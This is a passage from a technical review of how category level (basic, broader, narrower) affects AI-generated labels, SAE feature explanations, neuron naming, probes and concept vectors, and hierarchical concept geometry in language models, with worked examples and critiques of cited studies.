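Researchers increasingly have models write labels, so it matters whether models share the human preference for the basic level. Sawyer and colleagues tested two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D. They picked 50 pictures at random from each Ecoset category, 28,250 in total, and asked the models to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's Ecoset name. By this measure, 60 per cent of Llama's answers and 52 per cent of Molmo's were basic.

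Sawyer and colleagues used 50 per cent as their baseline because people use the basic level most often. This is a weak test. With three levels, the most common one could account for as little as 34 per cent of answers, so a model could favour the basic level and still score below 50 per cent. A model that scores above 50 per cent can also be very unlike people, who gave basic-level names 99 per cent of the time in the naming experiment by Rosch and colleagues. A better test would compare the number of basic names with the numbers of broader and narrower ones, but Sawyer and colleagues did not count broader and narrower names separately. They treated every answer without the Ecoset name as broader or narrower, although some could have been synonyms or mistakes.

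Matching words can overcount or undercount basic names. "Kitchen chair" contains "chair", so it would count as basic even though it is a subordinate name. "Sofa" would not count as basic if the dataset's name for the object were "couch".

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used a more informative measure, which compares the path from the top of a taxonomy to the model's answer with the path to the correct label. If A(*x*) is the category *x* together with every category above it, then

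precision = |A(answer) ∩ A(label)| / |A(answer)|

recall = |A(answer) ∩ A(label)| / |A(label)|,

where the vertical bars count categories and ∩ means those that both paths share. Suppose the path to the correct label is thing, animal, dog, Labrador. The answer "dog" shares three categories with it, so its precision is 3/3 = 1 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. "Animal" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while "poodle" scores 0.75 on both. An answer that is correct but too broad therefore has perfect precision and lower recall.

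They then used large samples of paired category names to check whether simpler text comparisons give similar results. Whether one name contained the other barely correlated with precision and recall (0.02 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This doesn't invalidate counting one particular name, which is all Sawyer and colleagues needed for their headline figures, but it suggests that word matching cannot show how far the remaining answers were from the basic level.

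In a second run, Sawyer and colleagues asked each model to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, claim to be one, and then describe the picture. The share of basic names fell to 54 per cent for Llama and 49 per cent for Molmo. The published test statistics for these falls, 77 and 17, are too large. Calculating them from the counts gives about 14 and 7, which still makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

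Sawyer and colleagues interpreted the falls in basic names as the same shift that Tanaka and Taylor had found in human experts. But Tanaka and Taylor counted narrow names directly, whereas a fall in basic names could have other causes. For example, the expert answers began with a statement about the expert but had the same limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some may have ended before naming the object.

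### Later tests and differences between models

A later test sorted correct answers by specificity. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft. A second language model compared each answer with the correct label and classified it as wrong, a refusal, generic, less specific, specific or more specific. "Dog" for a Samoyed counted as generic, and "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler as less specific.

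For cars and aircraft, almost 75 per cent of the answers were generic. A basic-level preference would produce this result, because the correct labels for the cars included the brand, model and year, and most people would just write "car". However, "generic" covers anything much broader than the correct label, so "vehicle" would presumably count too. The result shows that the model's names were broad, but not that they clustered at the basic level.

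The model could often give a narrower name than its usual answer. When Angheben and colleagues ran it 64 times on each picture and used the correct label to choose the best answer, the chosen answers were much more specific and more often correct, though some of the improvement could come from lucky guesses. They suggest that the model gives generic names more often because those are more common in its training data. Asking it to be specific made its answers narrower but also less accurate. When they used only pictures of birds to train it to give the narrowest name it could get right, its answers on the other subjects became more specific without that loss of accuracy.

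These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may be easier to direct. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that larger commercial models followed requests for a particular level of specificity better than smaller public ones did. The default level also varies with the subject. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models mostly agreed with people on typical colours, but overall they used 21 common colour terms, compared with the 11 basic ones in human studies. Some models used only the core terms, while others added words for lightness.

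The level of an automated label may depend partly on which model writes it, even when the models are strong and have the same information. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) compared names that Claude and ChatGPT gave to groups of items in a hierarchy. The two mostly agreed when a group had distinctive properties of its own. Otherwise, Claude tended to choose a general name and ChatGPT a specific one, often based on a single item in the group. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't establish a stable difference between the two companies' models.

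### Automated explanations of SAE features

To describe an SAE feature, a language model has to find what many passages have in common, instead of naming one object. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed several checks on these descriptions. For the check they call *clarity*, a language model writes new texts using only the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random ones. If *p* is the chance that a text based on the description activates the feature more than a random text does, then

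clarity = |2*p* − 1|.

A useless description gives *p* = 0.5 and a clarity of 0. A clarity of 0.5 means the new text has the higher activation in three out of four comparisons.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Texts based on that description did not reliably activate the feature. The description still did well on two checks that used existing text, presumably because passages with the expression contain the word "belt". The description covers too many texts, but this is not quite a mistake of category level, because having experience under one's belt is not a kind of belt.

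Puri and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, trained on the same small language model. The average clarity of their own descriptions fell from 0.57 for the smaller SAE to 0.46 for the larger one. For descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, it fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe precisely. This is plausible, but they did not measure how narrow the features were, and a description can also have low clarity because it is wrong. Average clarity also varied with the model that wrote the descriptions, from 0.39 with a very small model to 0.61 with GPT-4o.

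*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer examples of overly broad descriptions. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, had a Neuronpedia description about coding syntax, web development and programming instructions. When a language model wrote a text to match that description, the feature did not activate at all. The paper's own system described the feature as references to the programming language Dart and some of its software libraries, and a text based on this description activated the feature strongly.

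The researchers built the system by training a language model to describe a feature from its direction. For each feature, the model proposed several descriptions, and a second model wrote texts from each one. They then trained the first model to prefer descriptions whose texts activated the feature more. In two other cases, this training changed the description. "Naval ships and their specifications" became a description of how the Royal Navy built, commissioned and cancelled ships, and "HTML tags and their attributes" became the tags for superscript text.

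Neuronpedia's descriptions also made unrelated features sound alike. Its description of a feature for styling web pages was "technical terms related to web development and design", and its description of one for setting up databases was "technical terms related to databases and software development". One measure captures how often features with very different directions received similar descriptions. Neuronpedia's standard descriptions scored 15.9 per cent on it, those that Claude wrote for the site scored 6.7, and those from He and colleagues scored 3.7. Much of the vagueness therefore came from the method and model used to write the descriptions, not from the features.

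However, He and colleagues' training method could make descriptions too specific. It scored each description by the highest activation that any of its texts produced. If a feature responded to all dogs, texts about Labradors could activate it just as strongly as texts about a mixture of breeds, so "Labradors" could score as well as "dogs". Similarly, the successful Dart text shows that the feature responds to that kind of Dart code, but not that it responds to all Dart code or only to Dart. By contrast, Puri and colleagues note that scores tend to favour broad explanations when a language model has to predict a feature's activations from its description. A preference for one level may therefore come from the scoring rule as well as from the language model.

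### How many explanations fail, and why

A low score does not show whether the description is bad or the feature itself has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) makes this criticism of most existing evaluations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by having people judge features. Three interpretability researchers used its software to diagnose all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they could read 20 passages that activated it and three descriptions by different language models. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier then extended their judgements to the rest.

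| Final category | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Well explained | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in the activating passages | 43–46% |
| Description missed a shared context or surface pattern | 5–9% |
| Two features divided one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

These figures suggest that most failures came from the SAE and relatively few from the descriptions, but they are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set that one of them had prepared with help from a language model, using a score that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. The researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels the classifier added, which made up nearly all of the total, scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

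The categories also don't include one for descriptions that are too broad. The Dart feature's description would probably count as having missed a shared context, but so would one that left out the tone of the passages, which has nothing to do with a taxonomy. The 5 to 9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often automated explanations are too broad.

### Has anyone found a basic-level bias?

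No published study appears to have measured a basic-level bias in automated explanations of SAE features, but there are some reasons to expect one. The language models that write the explanations learned from human text, and vision-language models often choose broad names for pictures even when they can produce narrower ones. EleutherAI, a research organisation, reports that language models' explanations of features are similar to those that people write, although it did not compare the category levels of the explanations.

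But overly broad descriptions do not by themselves show a basic-level bias. "Technical terms" is very general, and nobody has established whether the basic level for computer code is "programming", "web development" or "Dart". Features also differ in level, so a broad description could be correct for one feature and wrong for another. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that Templeton and colleagues found features as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge and as general as transit infrastructure.

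To test for the bias, researchers would need to determine each feature's level from its activations on, for example, Labradors, other dogs and other animals, and then check which level its description names. A basic-level bias would tend to produce the description "dogs" for both Labrador features and animal features. A general preference for broad words would make the Labrador descriptions too broad but leave the animal descriptions correct. The examples from Puri and colleagues and from He and colleagues are mostly narrow features with broad descriptions, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

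## Does changing the label set change what a probe or a named neuron shows?

Changing the labels or the contrast set, without changing the model, can give a neuron a different name and a probe a different direction. This follows partly from the math behind the methods. Experiments on real models also support it, but many of them changed the pictures or the type of label as well as the category level, so they are better evidence that labels matter than of how much category level matters.

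### How the scoring rule affects the level of a name

Suppose an image dataset has 400 equal-sized regions that show animals. Of these, 100 show dogs, including 20 that show Labradors, and a neuron responds most strongly to exactly the 100 dog regions. Network Dissection's overlap score, intersection over union, is then 1 for "dog", 100/400 = 0.25 for "animal" and 20/100 = 0.2 for "Labrador". If the label set has no "dog", the method names the neuron "animal", with a score well above the 0.04 threshold. Someone who sees only the name and the score can't tell that the name is too broad.

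When the right level is missing, the neuron's name depends on the sizes of the remaining categories. If the neuron covers *n* regions, the narrower label covers *s* and the broader label covers *L*, then the narrower label scores *s*/*n* and the broader one scores *n*/*L*. The broader label therefore scores higher when *n*² is greater than *s* × *L*. In the example, 10,000 is greater than 8,000, so the neuron is named "animal". With 30 Labradors instead of 20, the narrower label would score higher, so the name can depend on how many Labradors the dataset's creators happened to collect.

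Other scores can give a different answer for the same neuron. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu) also uses *recall*, the share of a label's regions that the neuron covers. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that works with whole images. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that a random image with the label activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table applies all three scores to the example. For the AUC, each region counts as an image, the neuron is assumed to be equally active on every dog and inactive on everything else, and ties count as half.

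| Score | "Labrador" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 1 | 0.625 |

Without the label "dog", the neuron's name is "animal" by overlap and "Labrador" by both recall and AUC. Recall leaves out the 80 other dogs on which the neuron is active. AUC includes them, but they are a tiny fraction of the 19,980 regions without Labradors.

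Massidda and Bacciu found a similar difference in a real network, a scene classifier with the common ResNet-18 design. For one neuron, the label with the highest overlap was "house", followed by "shelter" and "building". The labels with the highest recall were "bandstand", "pavilion" and "shed". Things from both lists appeared in the pictures that activated the neuron most.

Bykov and colleagues also compared the labels that different scores select. In a late layer of another ResNet-18 scene classifier, the labels with the best AUC had an average overlap of 0.006, while those with the best overlap averaged 0.058. Most of INVERT's labels for these neurons would therefore have failed Network Dissection's threshold.

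### Adding broader labels from a taxonomy

If a dataset lacks a level of categories, researchers can build it from the labels already there. Massidda and Bacciu linked Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet, then merged the regions of narrower categories to form broader ones, so that regions marked "dog" or "cat" also counted as "animal". This increased the number of labels to 1,177.

The added labels made up 43 per cent of the new list. In AlexNet, an older image network, they accounted for more than half of the labels that matched at least one neuron by overlap. The model and the pictures stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the original label set lacked broader descriptions that fit. It does not show that the broader descriptions were better, because a neuron that passed the threshold for both "dog" and "animal" would count as a match for each.

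Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader WordNet categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested 50 random neurons from each of four networks on 50,000 images. Even with the broader labels available, the label with the highest AUC was typically a single narrow class. To get broader names, the researchers had to require each name to cover a minimum share of the images. They also allowed names that combined several labels with "or" and "not". The table shows how the name of one ResNet-18 neuron changed as they raised the minimum.

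| Minimum share of images | Name of the neuron | Share covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.5% | recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

This comes close to changing only the level of the label, because the neuron, the pictures and the available labels all stayed the same. The lower AUC of the broader names suggests that the neuron responds to certain large vehicles and not to motor vehicles in general. Readers could not learn this from the final name alone, so it helps to publish the scores of the broader and narrower alternatives too.

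A taxonomy cannot help when the right concept is missing at every level. INVERT originally named another neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 ImageNet pictures with artificial watermarks, half in Chinese characters and half in Latin letters, and the best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron had one of the three strongest connections to the network's "carton" output, so the original name had hidden a flaw in how the network recognised cartons.

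### How the contrast set changes a concept vector

For a probe or a concept vector, the researcher chooses the name in advance, but the contrast set can change the level of the direction that goes with it. A simple model shows how. Suppose the activations for a picture of a Labrador are the sum

**m** + **a** + **d** + **l**,

where **m** is common to all pictures, **a** to all animals, **d** to all dogs and **l** to all Labradors. One simple way to make a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of the contrast set from the average activations of the Labradors.

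| Contrast set | Its average activations | Labradors minus contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures without animals | **m** | **a** + **d** + **l** |
| Other kinds of animal | **m** + **a** | **d** + **l** |
| Other breeds of dog | **m** + **a** + **d** | **l** |

The table leaves out the components specific to cats, poodles and so on. Their average is small if the contrast set contains many different kinds. A contrast set of random pictures would give nearly the same result as one of pictures without animals. If one in ten of the random pictures showed an animal, the animal component would shrink by a tenth.

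All three vectors would be labeled "Labrador", but they can point in very different directions. Researchers usually compare directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose that **a**, **d** and **l** are perpendicular and have lengths 3, 2 and 1. The first and last vectors in the table then have a cosine similarity of 1/√14, or about 0.27. A "Labrador" vector and a "poodle" vector that both use pictures without animals as the comparison have a similarity of 13/14, or about 0.93. So two vectors with the same label can differ more than two with different labels.

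A probe with this problem can still have high accuracy on a test set. If researchers use **a** + **d** + **l** as a probe, a Labrador scores 3² + 2² + 1² = 14 above a picture without animals, a poodle 13 and a cat 9. With the cutoff halfway, at 7, the probe separates Labradors from buildings perfectly, but it also classifies poodles and cats as Labradors.

A trained classifier can give more weight to the components that separate its examples most reliably, so the proportions would differ from those produced by subtracting averages. But training penalises the classifier for using the animal component only if the contrast set includes other animals. The same problem arises with probes for harm, where the contrast set could be harmless text or other kinds of harm.

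*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used both distant and close contrast sets. The researchers trained a "snakes" probe on pictures from 17 ImageNet snake classes and an equal number of random pictures of other things. A probe can separate these two sets by detecting reptiles in general, or scales. When they restricted the probe to a few neurons and estimated which of the model's training pictures most influenced its predictions, nearly all the pictures at both extremes had a honeycomb-like texture resembling snake scales.

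Konz and colleagues' other concept was a visual pattern in which fine detail meets a smooth area, such as where fur meets a plain background. They worried that a probe trained against random pictures might detect any boundary, so they trained new probes to separate this pattern from other boundaries. The new probes were right about 75 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, but the validation set had only 20 images.

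The researchers concluded that their original probes could tell the pattern from a simple boundary, but the result shows only that the activations contain the information needed to tell them apart. The original probes were trained on different examples and might still have relied on boundaries. Testing those probes, without retraining, on the pictures of other boundaries would have checked this more directly.

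### One scene classifier and two label sets

The most extensive direct test of how labels affect these methods comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used two labelled datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to analyse one ResNet-18 network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

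They first used Network Dissection to name neurons in the network's last layer before its output. For 123 neurons, both datasets gave a label above the threshold. The two labels were very different for 60 of these neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. The table shows examples, with overlap scores in brackets.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
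| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 30 | house (0.094) | building (0.043) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so "pool table" and "horse" might both have been correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their names, so polysemantic neurons explain few of the differences.

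Most of the striking examples, such as "pool table" and "horse", are changes of subject rather than level, since neither category includes the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted "plant" and "potted plant" as similar names, so their total of 60 leaves out the clearest changes of level. The full list has five neurons with this pair of names. Three other neurons received the label "plant" from Pascal, so these five did not get the narrower name merely because the broader one was missing. Neither dataset consistently gave the broader name, as the change from "house" to "building" shows.

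The researchers next trained concept vectors for 32 labels that appeared in more than 1 per cent of the images across the two datasets, with one vector per dataset for each label. The two vectors for a label had an average cosine similarity of 0.078 according to the text, or 0.087 according to the table. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired vectors were only slightly more alike than unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". The vectors still predicted their labels well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

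Vectors can have low similarity without representing different levels, because many different sets of weights can classify the same pictures well, especially when neurons carry overlapping information. Comparing vectors trained on two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference arises without a change of dataset.

In another test, each scene was explained by the labels that best predicted the network's answer. The main labels for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

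### Separating level from the pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues attributed these differences mainly to the images. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The researchers also retrained the network's final layer on each dataset to reproduce its original answers. The retrained version matched the original on 75.7 per cent of images for ADE20k and 63.7 per cent for Pascal, so Pascal's images were apparently less like the network's training images.

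These differences affect both methods. Network Dissection looks for each neuron's strongest activations within the dataset, so a dataset full of animals can yield different regions as well as different labels. For a "dog" concept vector, the contrast set is the pictures without that label, which also differ between the datasets. The experiment therefore shows that the dataset as a whole has a large effect, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from category level. To isolate level, researchers would need to label the same pictures at several levels, as Massidda and Bacciu, and also Bykov and colleagues, did for neurons. Konz and colleagues also found that their probes trained on Broden did not work well on ImageNet pictures.

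A label can also be a poor explanation because it is harder to recognise than the thing it is supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for Broden's labels on activations from a network trained to classify ImageNet, then compared their accuracy with that of the scene classifier on its scenes. The median accuracy, adjusted for how common each category is, was 7.6 per cent for Broden's labels and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while the five labels that contributed most to its explanation scored between 9.6 per cent ("screen door") and 39.9 per cent ("toilet").

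A toilet is part of a bathroom, not a kind of bathroom, so this comparison is between a part and a whole rather than between levels of a taxonomy. It still undermines the assumption that a network must recognise the more detailed labels first and build the general answer from them. The gap was even larger for CUB, the bird dataset, where the median was 2.3 per cent for attributes and 65.9 per cent for species.

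Including every possible level would make explanations harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 100 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture. They found 72 per cent of the concepts present when given a list of eight, but only 57 per cent when given a list of 32. A researcher can score thousands of labels automatically, but has to choose a few to show to people.

### Three sources of names for the same neurons

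A later experiment kept the network the same and varied the source of the names more widely. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and named the 64 neurons in one of its last layers. Their main method searched a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia. For each neuron, it compared pictures that produced at least 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation with pictures that produced at most 20 per cent. It then looked for a category that covered the first group and excluded the second. If *P* and *N* are the two groups, the score is

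coverage = (pictures in *P* that fit the category + pictures in *N* that do not) / (all pictures in *P* and *N*).

The contrast-set effect applies to this score too. If a neuron responds to dogs and *N* contains no other animals, "dog" and "animal" have the same coverage. A hierarchy with two million categories does not help to choose between them unless the pictures include animals other than dogs.

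The other two sources were an automated method that chose from the 20,000 most common English words, and GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in each group of pictures. To check a name, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and confirmed it if at least 80 per cent of the pictures they used activated the neuron. The Wikipedia hierarchy provided confirmed names for 20 neurons, the common words for 8 and GPT-4 for 27.

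For one neuron, the three names were "night table", "dresser" and "bedroom". All three passed, with 90, 95 and 98 per cent of pictures activating the neuron, so the check gave no clear reason to choose one over the others. The neuron might respond to bedrooms, to bedroom furniture, or to a visual pattern common to both. GPT-4 may also have favoured scenes because it was instructed to name "classes of objects or general scenario".

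The 80 per cent rule can catch a name that is too broad, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds only to Labradors, if most of the dog pictures show other breeds. It cannot catch a name that is too narrow. A neuron that responds to every dog would pass for "Labrador", because every picture of a Labrador activates it.

Dalal and colleagues measured how often neurons were active on pictures that did not fit their names. One neuron, named "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a road), was active on 96 per cent of pictures found with that name and on 85 per cent of the others. When the researchers counted only activations above 40 per cent of the neuron's maximum, the rate for the other pictures fell to about 20 per cent. The apparent breadth of a neuron therefore depends on the activation threshold.

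### Models with labels at two levels

Some researchers build the levels of category labels into the model itself. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates how strongly each named concept, such as "black and white fur", appears in a picture, and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called HIL-CBM, which has two lists of concepts. It uses the more general list to predict a category such as "dog" and the more specific list to predict a class such as "Tibetan mastiff".

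Xie and colleagues deliberately left out other levels. They excluded "animal" because it depends on properties that are hard to see in a picture, such as being alive, and "canine" because nearby levels may have similar concepts and unfamiliar names may not help users. These choices are reasonable for explaining pictures, but they mean that nobody can use the model to find out whether a network has an "animal" or "canine" direction.

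The upper level is broader in some datasets than in others. For ImageNet, GPT-4 sorted the 1,000 classes into 61 groups, which Xie and colleagues call basic-level categories. Wang and Cottrell's crowdworkers had found 308 basic categories for the same classes, so many of the 61 groups are probably broader than the basic level. For CUB, GPT-4 sorted 200 species into 70 groups. These are all groups of birds, so most are narrower than the basic level.

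HIL-CBM classified 75.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly at the lower level, compared with 72.0 per cent for LF-CBM, an earlier model with a single list of concepts. Giving LF-CBM as many concepts as HIL-CBM has in its two lists raised LF-CBM's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Xie and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy, rather than the number of concepts, caused the improvement.

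Their other results suggest that adding a second level of labels did little by itself. When they trained the two levels separately, without the terms that encourage them to agree, accuracy on ImageNet was also 72.0 per cent. On CUB it was 73.9 per cent, slightly below LF-CBM's 74.3. The gain came from training the levels to use similar parts of the picture and give compatible answers. Even after this training, the two answers for an ImageNet picture were incompatible about 16 per cent of the time.

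In a study with 50 people and 35 pictures, HIL-CBM's explanations scored 3.39 out of 5 for helping people understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for LF-CBM's. The scores for how accurate the explanations seemed were 3.38 and 2.84. People seem to find explanations at two levels more helpful. But their ratings can't establish that an explanation describes the model correctly, because they saw only the explanation, not the computation behind it.

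### Which levels a study can tell apart

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a more general account of why results depend on the examples and tests researchers use. They borrow the idea of *identifiability* from statistics. A study can identify an answer only if its evidence rules out the alternatives. If several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the study can only narrow the answer down to that group.

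Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The two look, weigh and feel the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, what researchers can find in a network depends on how they interact with it, including which inputs they try and which activations they change.

If every animal in a dataset is a Labrador, then "Labrador", "dog" and "animal" mark the same pictures, even though they are labels at different category levels. Any method that relies only on those labels and the model's activations must give all three the same score, and adding more pictures of Labradors won't change that. Adding poodles separates "Labrador" from "dog", but separating "dog" from "animal" requires pictures of animals that aren't dogs.

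Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic. Suppose all the positive texts in a study are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. A method that learns from these texts has no way to distinguish sentiment from topic, so a "sentiment" direction may represent both.

They also offer another explanation for the low similarity between concept vectors from different datasets. A model might represent a concept with several directions together. A probe reduces these to a single direction, which can depend on what varies most in its training examples. The two "rock" vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues found could therefore each be a partial but valid description, though this is an argument rather than a finding about those vectors. Researchers could test it by checking whether each vector still works on the other dataset's pictures.

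A "Labrador" probe that really detects animals can separate Labradors from buildings, but it will fail to separate them from other dogs. It may still be good enough for users who need only the first task. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar view, that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen tasks. They reply that success on one task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere.

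## Do models themselves represent categories at several levels?

If a network has separate directions for "animal", "dog" and "Labrador", a label at any of these levels can match something in the network, and the label set only determines which direction researchers find. If the network has a direction for "animal" alone, the extra specificity of a "Labrador" probe comes from the label rather than the network. Evidence on which case holds comes from the geometry of language models, a theory of how networks learn, and image networks trained with different labels or with none.

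### A geometry for broad and narrow categories

A language model has a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In its last step, it multiplies its activations by each vector and gives the highest probabilities for the next token to those with the largest products. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) used these vectors to study how a model represents a category and the narrower categories inside it.

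Their argument starts from steering. Adding an "animal" vector to the activations should make all animal words more likely, but it should not change the odds of "dog" against "cat". If it did, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something narrower. Every animal word must therefore extend equally far along the animal vector. The "dog" vector then extends exactly as far in that direction as the animal vector itself, and anything else it contains must be perpendicular:

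**v**(animal) · (**v**(dog) − **v**(animal)) = 0.

For example, if **v**(animal) is (3, 0) and **v**(dog) is (3, 2), the difference is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to **v**(animal) because 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. The two category vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.83, rather than the 0 of perpendicular vectors, because **v**(dog) contains all of **v**(animal) plus a part of its own. The earlier example of a Labrador's activations as a sum of animal, dog and Labrador components assumed this structure, and Park and colleagues give a reason to expect it.

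The researchers tested the idea on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and reported similar results for Llama-3-8B. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. A category as narrow as "Labrador" could not qualify, so the test covers fairly broad categories and provides no evidence about the narrowest ones.

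Park and colleagues first *whitened* the token vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then fitted a vector for each category to 70 per cent of its words. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the remaining words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the remaining words also scored close to 0. Gemma's token vectors therefore contain something that members of a category share, including members not used in the fitting.

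A further test steered the model by adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22. The odds for a typical pair of one reptile word and one mammal word therefore changed by a factor of about three, but increases and decreases nearly cancelled out across pairs.

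### Would any categories pass the test?

The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was also near zero across WordNet, as the formula predicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because arbitrary lists of words can produce the same result. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent category has *n* words, the dot product of its vector with itself is 1/*n*. Its dot product with the average of any subset of those words is also 1/*n*. The parent vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two averages, whatever the words mean.

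Park and colleagues found this effect when they shuffled the vectors, so they drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category. The child's sample was then no longer a subset of the parent's. With separate samples, the calculation with averages gives arbitrary categories a cosine between −0.16 and −0.24 if the child has between a quarter and half of the parent's words. The shuffled vectors gave about −0.2, while Gemma's real vectors stayed near zero. The researchers also tried a random category as the parent, which gave a cosine far from zero, but almost any vectors would give that result. When two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71.

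Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening and high dimensionality explain the geometry. Their simplest example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a six-dimensional space, where whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. They then call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and *a* a special kind of blegg, a "lant". The formula holds for these invented categories, although the published version adds the three vectors when it should average them.

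Gemma's roughly 256,000 token vectors cannot all be perpendicular in only 2,048 dimensions, but random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in size. Golechha and colleagues made five nonsense categories, each from about 100 unrelated objects, and obtained diagrams much like those Park and colleagues published for animals. Random, untrained token vectors also gave similar diagrams.

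They also object that words for joy scored around zero on a "sadness" vector, when opposites should score below zero. This objection is less damaging, because Park and colleagues' definition gives every word outside a category a score of zero, and joy and sadness are both emotions. But a score of zero does mean that subtracting the "sadness" vector would not make a model write about joy.

The shuffled and 70 per cent controls address part of the criticism by Golechha and colleagues, although Park and colleagues had added them before it was published. Nonsense categories can reproduce the right angles, so the angles alone would not show that a model distinguishes "animal" from "dog". The test with held-out words is better evidence that the model represents these categories, because shuffled vectors failed it.

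### An explanation from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but give it a simpler cause. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism", for example, even after allowing for how common each word is. Nava and Wyart fitted a curve to this tendency,

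co-occurrence = 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*),

where *d* is the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.

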